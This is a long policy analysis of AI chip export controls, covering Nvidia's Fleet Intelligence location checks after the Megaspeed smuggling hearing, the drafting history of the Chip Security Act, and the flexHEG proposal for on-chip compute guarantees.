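On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he insisted that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion, and in October 2026 the company was still calling the amount diverted insignificant.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Earlier in 2026 Huang had defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had studied all its GPU deployments and "counted every one". But at the hearing he said that chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside. According to The Korea Times'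 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

Both of Huang's statements could be true, because a chip in a box has not been deployed. But a timing check doesn't work on a boxed chip, as Avellar and Grunewald had pointed out. If the regulator allows three months for installation, a smuggler has three months to ship the boxes to China. The check would still expose the loss when the deadline passed, and Nvidia could stop selling to that buyer. That is a serious threat to a company that hopes to keep buying chips, but a shell company has usually bought all it wanted by then.

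Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as one of Nvidia's measures for detecting and preventing diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. The tool may well help detect diversion, but it could prevent it only by making smugglers afraid of being caught, since it cannot stop a chip from leaving or from working once it arrives.

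### Why pings and inspectors need each other

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to verify where chips are. They judged the two best methods to be physical inspections and ping-based location verification, in which the chip answers signals from a server. In an accompanying cost-benefit analysis, pings were more cost-effective, but CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections.

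Combining pings with inspections makes sense because the two methods fail in different circumstances. Pings can expose dummy servers that would fool an inspector. They don't work on a chip in a box, but an inspector can open the box, choose some chips at random and ask the owner to power them on. Pings also help inspectors decide where to go. If 9,800 of a company's 10,000 chips answer quickly from the right place, the inspectors can concentrate on the other 200 and check only a few of the rest, in case the owner has copied their keys.

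However, CSET's recommendation depends on inspectors being able to get in. Megaspeed's refusal was itself informative, and Nvidia acted on it, but Megaspeed had already received a great many chips. Under a sales contract, a refused inspection could count as a failed check and automatically suspend further deliveries, so nobody at Nvidia would have to decide whether to offend a large customer.

### How much has Fleet Intelligence proved?

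The evidence that location checks are feasible is fairly good. A demonstration has worked on the H100, and Nvidia has a product in use on more than 100,000 GPUs. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could comply with a legal requirement for location checks, but according to Infobae's account of the interview, they never put this in writing. An industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called such requirements potentially unworkable.

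The coverage figure, which comes from Nvidia, is less impressive than it sounds. Trading Center notes that nobody can calculate what share of relevant GPUs the tool covers without knowing how many there are in total. One leading AI developer may use as many chips as the tool covers for a single training run. Customers who joined while the tool was optional also presumably had the least to hide.

Neither Nvidia nor anyone else appears to have published error rates for location checks. If one check in a thousand failed by accident, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and investigators might start to ignore them. Repeating a check removes errors caused by brief network congestion, but not errors caused by a data centre's connection always taking a long route.

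There is also no public test of the software against an owner who is trying to cheat. Such a test would give a team some enrolled GPUs and a few months to try to move them without detection. The team could alter the agent, slow the network down or try to extract keys. The test should include Hopper chips, which are the easiest to cheat with because they lack attestation. Results from 100,000 GPUs with cooperative owners are good evidence that the software runs reliably, but very little evidence that it would catch smugglers.

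The agent is open source, so outsiders can read its code and see what it is meant to collect, but they cannot check in the same way what Nvidia's servers do with the data or how the company decides that a location looks suspicious.

### What a flaw would cost

If someone found a bug that let owners falsify the agent's reports, Nvidia could release a corrected version and require neoclouds to install it. Chips would keep working in the meantime, which is an advantage over offline licensing, where a mistake could halt a customer's business. The Commerce Department would have to recheck sites it had approved based on those reports, and CSET's inspectors would be useful for that. The more officials had cut back on inspections because the tool was cheaper, the longer the rechecking would take.

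An extracted key would do more lasting harm, because Nvidia cannot replace it with an update. A copied key can be used to impersonate only one chip, but an extraction method that works on one chip will probably work on others of the same type. Verifiers could then no longer be sure that a quick reply attributed to any chip of that generation came from the chip itself. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead, and their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It is unknown whether the method could tell 100,000 chips apart or resist an owner who tried to imitate one.

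The most damaging flaw might be one that exposes customers' data. Fleet Intelligence gathers detailed data from companies in many countries and stores it with an American firm. A breach could reveal to competitors and foreign intelligence services how many GPUs each company has, where they are and how hard they are working. The Chinese regulator could then object to the tool without proving that anyone had built a backdoor on purpose. Buyers who had accepted the tool as harmless monitoring would have good reason to be wary of its successor, even if every location report had been accurate.

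How people interpret a flaw will also depend on what they think of Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips it is now checking. Gregory Allen, the founder of a technology analysis firm, told NPR in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Nvidia's export-control executives admitted in 2025 that they had not read news reports about smuggling methods. He called the company's efforts "embarrassing". After the December interviews, lawmakers said that Huang had described his general counsel as responsible for export compliance, while the general counsel said he was not. Given this history, many people would take an honest programming error for negligence or something worse.

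Some of this risk is avoidable because timing checks do not have to go through Nvidia. Anyone with a landmark server and the chip's public key can time a signed reply from the chip, if the owner lets it answer. The Commerce Department, an allied government or, one day, an international inspectorate could run its own landmark servers. Each would still have to trust Nvidia's certificates and the chip's protection of its private key, but would not have to rely on Nvidia to take accurate measurements or to report a valuable customer.

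### Does anyone still see it as a maintenance tool?

In December 2025 Nvidia described the software as a tool for health and inventory, but by 30 November 2026 it was presenting the software as part of a set of changes designed to "combat smuggling and diversion". A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, calls the software Nvidia's anti-smuggling technology.

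It is too early to know whether buyers have also changed their minds. Nvidia argued in 2025 that customers abroad might stop buying its chips if they suspected tracking, but by August 2026 its sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero, so it had little left to lose there. The buyers that matter now are neoclouds in regions such as Southeast Asia and Europe. Most will probably comply because they need the chips, which would not show that they trust the tool. If companies outside the requirement keep installing it voluntarily, that would be better evidence of trust.

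Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence still cannot disable anything. But its assurance that customers could choose whether to take part lasted less than a year for the neoclouds. They may reasonably wonder how long the promise about kill switches will last, especially as Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. His proposal is separate from Nvidia's tool, and Congress may well reject it. But Chinese officials who said in 2025 that tracking and remote shutdown belonged together can now cite an American congressman who wants both.

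## The Chip Security Act

Nvidia imposed location checks on neoclouds as company policy and could drop them. The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 as H.R. 3447. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version, S. 1705, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

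As introduced, the bill included a modest requirement that would start soon and a procedure for adding stronger ones later. Huizenga has since cut that procedure back considerably.

### Location within 180 days, stronger mechanisms within three years

The original House of Representatives text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before anyone exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. The Secretary could choose any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Licence holders would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, that a different user had it, or that someone had tried to tamper with it.

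Within a year of enactment, the Secretary also had to assess what else, if anything, the chips should have. The assessment had to cover:

- ways to stop people tampering with chips or disabling them;
- workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip is computing;
- ways to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally, which could include slowing it down or shutting it off.

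For each method, officials would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. The last estimate is a sensible requirement, given Petrie's worry about attacks that are easy to copy.

If the Secretary found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the bill obliged the Secretary to require them within two years of the assessment. So three years after enactment, exported chips might have had to report their workloads or include a way to be disabled, without another vote in Congress. Yearly reviews, starting by the end of the second year and continuing for three more, would cover newer mechanisms and whether chips with good security could go to more countries under looser rules.

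The law was meant to start small, but the assessment was due only about six months after the location requirement. Officials would therefore have had to choose the stronger mechanisms with very little experience of the weaker one.

### How Huizenga narrowed the bill

The bill's scope began to narrow almost at once. A July 2025 redraft, the House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the first deadline to a year, removed workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the assessment, and added a clause about kill switches. Huizenga kept these changes and added more in the version he proposed for the defence bill in June 2026, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

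| | Introduced text, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year, following a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
| What it requires | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year, with separate yearly reviews later | Within two years, then yearly for three more |
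| What the assessment must cover | Tampering, workload verification, changing how smuggled chips work, and anything else the Secretary chooses | Tampering, and anything else the Secretary chooses |
| If the Secretary finds a mechanism appropriate | "Shall" require it within two years | "May" require it within two years |
| Waiver | None | Available on grounds that include competitiveness and national security |
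| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | The law does not direct the Secretary to require them |

Under the amendment, officials no longer have to study workload verification, but they still can, because the Secretary may add any method for preventing unauthorised use. The change from "shall" to "may" is probably more important, because it lets a Secretary find that a stronger mechanism would work well and still not act on that finding.

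The June amendment also weakened the first requirement. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required chips to have reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The amendment requires it only as far as the Secretary's report recommends, so a Secretary who recommended little would not have to require much.

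Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long given how fast AI may advance. Under the amendment, a stronger mechanism might not be required until four years after enactment. Rehman acknowledges that these are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. An advantage of the slower schedule is that officials would have about a year of experience with the first requirement before they had to finish assessing improvements.

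Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga described the industry's role more positively in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), where he credited the administration's technical assistance and "industry feedback". Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, counted 31 lobbying firms registered on the bill.

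### A chip law that may not need a chip feature

Exporters could satisfy the June amendment without using anything on the chip. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. It also includes periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable. A third option is timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. The Secretary may accept other mechanisms or set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

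The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are promises made by people, unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. An American company can use them only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A large American cloud company running its own data centre in Japan might meet this condition, but a company that sells servers to a buyer it doesn't know in Malaysia would not.

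The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives a similar list of audits, legal attestations and location trackers for the committee's version. The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those tasks don't include inspecting data centres abroad, so exporters would presumably have to arrange and pay for most of the audits.

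This flexibility is useful. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that audits would work for data centres that are kept offline and so could not answer a server's signals. If somebody broke the location checks, Commerce could also switch to audits without a new law.

But exporters will tend to choose the cheapest and least intrusive option. If most of them choose audits and company statements, Commerce could run the scheme for years and learn little about how well chips' own security withstands a hostile owner. Audits can also be easy to prepare for. Rehman points out that the bill asks for periodic inspections, not random ones, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules, but the definition doesn't oblige it to.

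### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

Huizenga's amendment lists things that the law may not be read as directing the Secretary to do. One is to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Its two examples are a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

This clause would defeat any claim that the law obliges the Secretary to require kill switches in chips, but it doesn't bar the Secretary from requiring them. That matters because the same amendment gives the Secretary discretion to require stronger mechanisms later. Another item on the list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export control law, which are already broad.

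If a future Secretary wanted chips bound for a high-risk country to stop working without a valid licence, an exporter could object that the amendment allows only improvements to mechanisms that detect diversion, and that shutting down a chip doesn't detect anything. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the purpose of the law as a whole, and the kill-switch clause alone would not settle the matter.

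The clause also covers offline licensing and workload limits, since both can stop a chip. It does not obviously cover usage logging or workload verification, which only report information, so a Secretary could add those more easily.

Two small wording changes also affect how much protection the list gives. The July 2025 draft ruled out reading the bill as an order to "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for small risks. The July draft also ruled out reading the bill as requiring "hardware-based" location verification. A timing check with signed replies depends on a key in the chip's silicon, so a chipmaker might have argued that the draft excluded the most reliable kind of verification. The June version excludes only mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so a signed reply from an existing chip clearly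 qualifies.

### From a unanimous committee to the defence bill

Members of Congress often attach other measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted a House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to add the Chip Security Act to the bill, but the Act did not become law that year.

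On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to none. Some accounts describe a voice vote, but the legislative record reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a vote "by the Yeas and Nays", in which the clerk records each member's vote. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the count as 42–0.

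Huizenga then filed his amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill in June. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. The White House had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

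Politics had shifted in the bill's favour by then. The Democrats had just won control of both chambers, and Nvidia was under scrutiny over Megaspeed and over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Support was bipartisan, but Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had been holding out. He signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

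Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three bills, with what her sources called minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass the final package, and its text had not come out as of 4 December.

It is therefore uncertain which version of the Chip Security Act would become law. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that exporters will still have alternatives to tracking. Anyone worried about what comes after location checks will care a great deal whether the final text keeps the kill-switch clause, the waiver and the word "may".

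### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report in which former congressional staff said Nvidia had gone further in private in 2025. They said the company claimed that location tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. One former staff member said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

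The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Nvidia itself has described location verification in software as "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. Trade associations also want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it.

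The sponsors have clearly won the argument about feasibility. Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that a tracking tool can be built. The bill also allows only feasible techniques, so it is very unlikely to require a company to do something impossible.

The association has a better case on testing. The Action Fund cites examples such as GPS and ordinary measurements of network delay, but these mostly involve users with no reason to lie, so they don't make up for the lack of a public test against cheating owners. Commerce could escape the catch-22 by starting with a few thousand chips in one region, inviting outsiders to attack the system, and extending it if it held up. Huizenga's amendment would allow such a trial, because it lets the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by buyer, but it doesn't require one.

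### Does tracking make chips less secure?

Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that location tracking would create openings for hackers. In public, the company has focused its criticism on backdoors and kill switches. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it argued in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2025).

That is a strong argument, but a timing check doesn't need a backdoor. New code can still contain mistakes, and a badly written update could expose more than the chip's location. To address this, Huizenga would have officials study new vulnerabilities before they require stronger mechanisms, and prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when they write the requirements.

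Neither safeguard fully protects the records. Both the original bill and the amendment let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each one. Like Nvidia's own records, the register would be worth stealing, even if Commerce compiled it entirely from paper audits and added no new code to any chip. Security concerns are therefore a reason to limit what the register holds and who can see it, as well as to keep the on-chip mechanism simple.

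### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Industry executives say compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Townhall's opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) offers a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers avoided those rules by selling satellites without American parts. The article's author voted for the change as a congressman and now considers it a mistake.

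The comparison fits export restrictions better than it fits location checks. The satellite rules made American parts harder to buy, while a location check leaves a lawful buyer with the same chip and performance. The article also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But American controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would give up Nvidia to avoid a location check.

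Still, the sponsors addressed the risk in the amendment. Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

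The sponsors also argue that tracking could increase exports, because officials who can check where chips are may let allies buy more of them. But the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the bill would lead Commerce to refuse more export licences. Both could happen, with trusted buyers getting more chips and doubtful ones fewer. However, the bill makes its new requirements binding but provides only for officials to recommend looser rules.

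### Foster's next bill

Foster's plans give some evidence to buyers who fear that location checks are only the beginning. He co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). The bill he plans for 2027 would add compulsory licence checks on every advanced chip.

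Foster's plan already combined tracking with licensing when he described it to Reuters, before the Chip Security Act existed. Huizenga's original text made tracking compulsory and left the question of altering smuggled chips for the Secretary to study. The redraft two months later removed the study. Foster now wants to bring back the licensing half of his plan as a separate law.

People who feared expansion were right that at least one of the bill's main supporters, Foster, always wanted more. But the Chip Security Act does not already provide it, since Foster evidently thinks he needs another law. Opponents would therefore have a public debate and a vote in which to stop him. Under the original bill, a Secretary could have made the same decision after a one-year study, giving buyers who had accepted location checks less warning.

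Foster's plan is harder to call staging in CNAS's sense, where each step must be shown to work before the next begins. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, the first requirement will be due in December 2027 and the first assessment of improvements in December 2028. Foster would introduce his bill before officials had results from either. His reason for wanting licences doesn't depend on those results, since even a perfect location check would leave a smuggler with a working chip. The order of the two bills seems to depend on what Congress is willing to pass rather than on what anyone has learned about the technology.

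Congress may move slowly enough for the missing evidence to arrive before it votes on licensing. The Chip Security Act has taken more than a year and a half to get this far, and a licensing bill would face much stronger opposition. Foster could also write the test into his bill, so that licensing would start only if location checks had run for a set period, outsiders had failed to break them cheaply, and diversion had continued anyway. Without such a condition, supporters could argue for licensing whether the checks worked or not, either because the chips had proved ready for licences or because tracking had proved insufficient, and foreign buyers would have good reason to resist even the location checks.

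## The flexHEG proposal for enforcing rules on the chip

Under the Chip Security Act and the licensing law Foster wants to add to it, the American government would decide what exported chips must report or block. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are an attempt to design chips that rival governments could trust equally. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's computations and can stop them. Several states could jointly control this second processor. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, developed the concept. ARIA then commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025.

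A state that limits its own AI training will want proof that its rivals are doing the same, but no state wants to show a rival its code and data. If both sides could find an inspector they trusted, that inspector could see everything and report only whether each side was complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview among the three reports, proposes using hardware as the inspector. It assumes that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, and acknowledges that major states are very unlikely to agree on a comprehensive scheme unless they come to believe this.

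### A second processor in a sealed box

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so the data and instructions that go in and the results that come out all pass through it. It can encrypt results so that only a chosen recipient can read them, sign statements about the chip's work, and block data, instructions or results. Its makers would publish the whole design so that outsiders could search it for backdoors. Nvidia would be unlikely to publish the design of an entire GPU, but the guarantee processor would be small and its design would reveal no trade secrets.

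It also has to check that the AI chip actually carried out its instructions. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that it recompute a random sample of the chip's results and compare the answers. They want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of the 192 units that do that chip's arithmetic.

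The enclosure protects both processors from physical tampering by the owner. Its wall might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it, and a battery could keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the device detects an intrusion, it erases its secrets, including its signing key, and can no longer attest to anything. Its makers could also design it to destroy the AI chip, for example by releasing a surge from a capacitor or igniting a thin layer of reactive material. The trigger for this would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

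Whether the chip has to destroy itself depends on what its owner is claiming. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for a claim about past work, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to believe the claim. But a promise not to train a large model for the next five years gives little assurance if the owner can openly break the seal and keep using the chip.

Such an enclosure is difficult to build because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure must let air or coolant through while keeping probes out. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

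### Who writes the rules

The same hardware can support very different schemes, depending on its firmware. In a verification-only scheme, the guarantee processor produces signed claims and stops nothing. In a rule-enforcing scheme, it blocks any computation that would break a rule. There are also arrangements in between:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens to a forbidden computation |
|---|---|---|
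| Verification only | The owner chooses what to disclose, unless a law compels it | It runs, but the owner can't prove compliance |
| Binding commitment | The owner adopts a rule for a fixed period and cannot revoke it | The chip refuses it |
| Operating licence | One government, or several jointly, approve particular users or training runs | The chip refuses it without a licence |
| Shared ruleset | A quorum of states sets the same rules for everyone | The chip refuses it |

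Binding commitments would let two governments restrain themselves without giving anyone else authority over their chips. Each would adopt the same rule for, say, two years and renew it well before it expired. If one side failed to renew on time, the other would have some warning before the rule lapsed.

The processor would accept changes to a shared ruleset only if enough of the authorised parties had signed them. If five of seven states had to sign, no state could impose a rule alone, and any three could block one. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes, so that adjusting a number within an agreed range needs fewer signatures than rewriting the system. An update could also change who signs future updates.

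Owners might ignore a new rule, so the processor could block the chip unless it had installed an update within, for example, the past three months. This would give whoever signs the updates a great deal of power. As a safeguard, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that chips could always fall back on a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips work together. But if someone found a loophole in those basic rules, nobody could force owners to replace them.

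Verification-only schemes are easier for buyers to accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that they would give states no new coercive power. The device itself would not, but a government could still pass a law forcing owners to hand over the claims. Unlike verification alone, enforced rules hold a government to its promise after it changes its mind. But a state that can make its own advanced chips could start making them without guarantee processors, so even a shared ruleset would not bind it permanently.

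### Counting the operations behind one model

Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, to train a model. A developer could claim that 80% of its data centre is serving customers when the whole building is working on one large training run. Counting each chip's operations would not expose this, because every chip would appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The processors also have to record which chips' computations contributed to which result.

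Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this:

1. The operator turns every chip off for long enough to clear its memory. When a chip starts again, its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor counts its operations, using performance counters, the instructions it sees or the chip's power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log listing every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
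4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already in the log, it keeps the higher count.
5. Adding up the log gives the total number of operations that could have contributed to the data. Under an enforced cap, the processor blocks any step that would take the total past 10²⁶.

The log has to list each chip's work separately to avoid double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add its 2,000 to B's 3,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries let A detect that its work has already been counted.

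Each entry takes up about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically send each other.

At the end of training, the processors can sign a claim that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. They can also account for all of a data centre's computing capacity. Suppose a data centre can perform 10²⁷ operations a month, and its processors certify that 7 × 10²⁶ were used to serve customers, 2 × 10²⁶ were used for weather simulations, and 10²⁶ went unused. Those figures add up to the full capacity, which leaves none for a secret training run on those chips.

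The obvious way to cheat is to stop just below the cap, save the half-trained model, and load it into a new session as "training data" with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect incoming data and sign its digital fingerprint, or that the processors accept only data whose fingerprint is some months old. With a three-month wait at each restart, reaching 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would take about two and a half years. Honest developers with fresh data would also have to accept either the audit or the wait, although small amounts could enter without either if the processors tracked the total.

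A developer could also train several models separately, each below the cap, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. The models exchange very little data, so the processors cannot easily detect that they belong together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring developers to report what each model is for and having regulators look for suspiciously similar training runs. Enforcing the cap then depends partly on developers' reports and regulators' judgement. The hardware cannot determine some things at all, such as whether a user searching for software vulnerabilities plans to repair or exploit them, because the search looks the same in both cases.

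### What the 2025 reports conceded

The original proposal was much more ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo seeking funders and research teams, required that even highly sophisticated attackers have "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the chip. Because the chip would enforce the rules by itself, governments would need no chip registry, location tracking or human inspections. By late August 2024, Petrie and colleagues still wanted chips that could resist attacks by states, but were unsure how much security engineers could achieve.

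The April 2025 reports treat the original vision as an ideal and widen the definition of flexHEG to include much weaker systems:

| | Original vision | April 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering | No viable bypass | Early versions may have to compromise on security |
| Checking compliance | The chip does it automatically | People may have to examine some records |
| Registry and inspections | Unnecessary | Probably necessary for early versions |
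| Enforcing rules | The purpose of the system | One option among several |
| Limits on future rules | Built into the chip | Probably not feasible at first |

Several of these concessions follow from one another. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to check whether a model meets the definition when its developer is trying to cheat, so some information has to go to human reviewers. Nobody can justify complete trust in an enclosure before it has been widely used, so inspectors need to look for tampering. They have to know where the chips are and who owns them, which requires a registry.

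Dalrymple had also wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that nobody could later make chips report to a government. But engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" exactly, then write a bottom layer of firmware to enforce the definition. Nobody could ever update that layer, so they would have to get it right the first time. Even if they did, the states in charge might choose not to restrict themselves.

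The registry weakens flexHEG's privacy advantage over the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department keep a similar list. FlexHEG would still keep some of that advantage, because inspectors could know where a chip was without learning what model it was training.

The memo argued for enforcing rules on the chip because punishment after the fact may be useless if one violation causes a catastrophe. Yet *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision, including its protection against compulsory reporting, is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, but without forced updates. Verification alone catches violators only after they have acted, so it protects owners better but gives up the memo's main reason for wanting the technology.

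### Starting from confidential computing

The 2025 reports also describe starting with confidential computing, which cloud companies already offer through trusted execution environments. The next step would be to add a programmable network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, and use it as the guarantee processor for one server or a small group. Locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras would provide most of the physical security.

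A network card is a convenient choice because it already handles traffic between servers, and Amazon makes its own cards with security functions. Its position also reduces the computing power needed for encryption. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic an H100 sends towards the wider network would take 0.5% as much computing power as the chip itself has, compared with 11% for all the traffic to and from its memory. However, the card has to read the chip's memory through other components, and a skilled attacker might be able to feed it false data.

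Governments could then require such systems for some exports. The 2025 overview cited a US framework from January of that year, which set security conditions for data centres in many countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. The Chip Security Act would not create the same demand for these systems, since exporters could comply through audits. The main remaining incentive for the plan's early steps is therefore companies' wish to protect their models from theft.

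Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, major states might adopt the existing system as a stopgap for an international agreement. They would review its design together, take sample chips apart to check them against the documents, and start work on a replacement.

For states that can't cooperate even that closely, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each device have two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to breach. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc build the other's processors, because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

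The 2024 interim report described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. They propose a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a version that works with leading AI chips. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and combining the results would take additional work.

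The memo's goal was to demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still placed flexHEG at an early design stage and cited an assessment that no on-chip mechanism had a functional prototype. Ansari worked from published papers, so private efforts may be further along. Earendil's self-destructing hardware, for example, could supply one of the missing parts.

### Ten thousand small locks, or the counters already there

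Ansari compares three designs for metering computation on the chip, including FlexHEG. FlexHEG concentrates security in the guarantee processor, which makes it easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats that processor defeats the whole mechanism on that device.

Petrie's security blocks, the successor to his firmware licences, avoid this by spreading the job across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signatures on new licences. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

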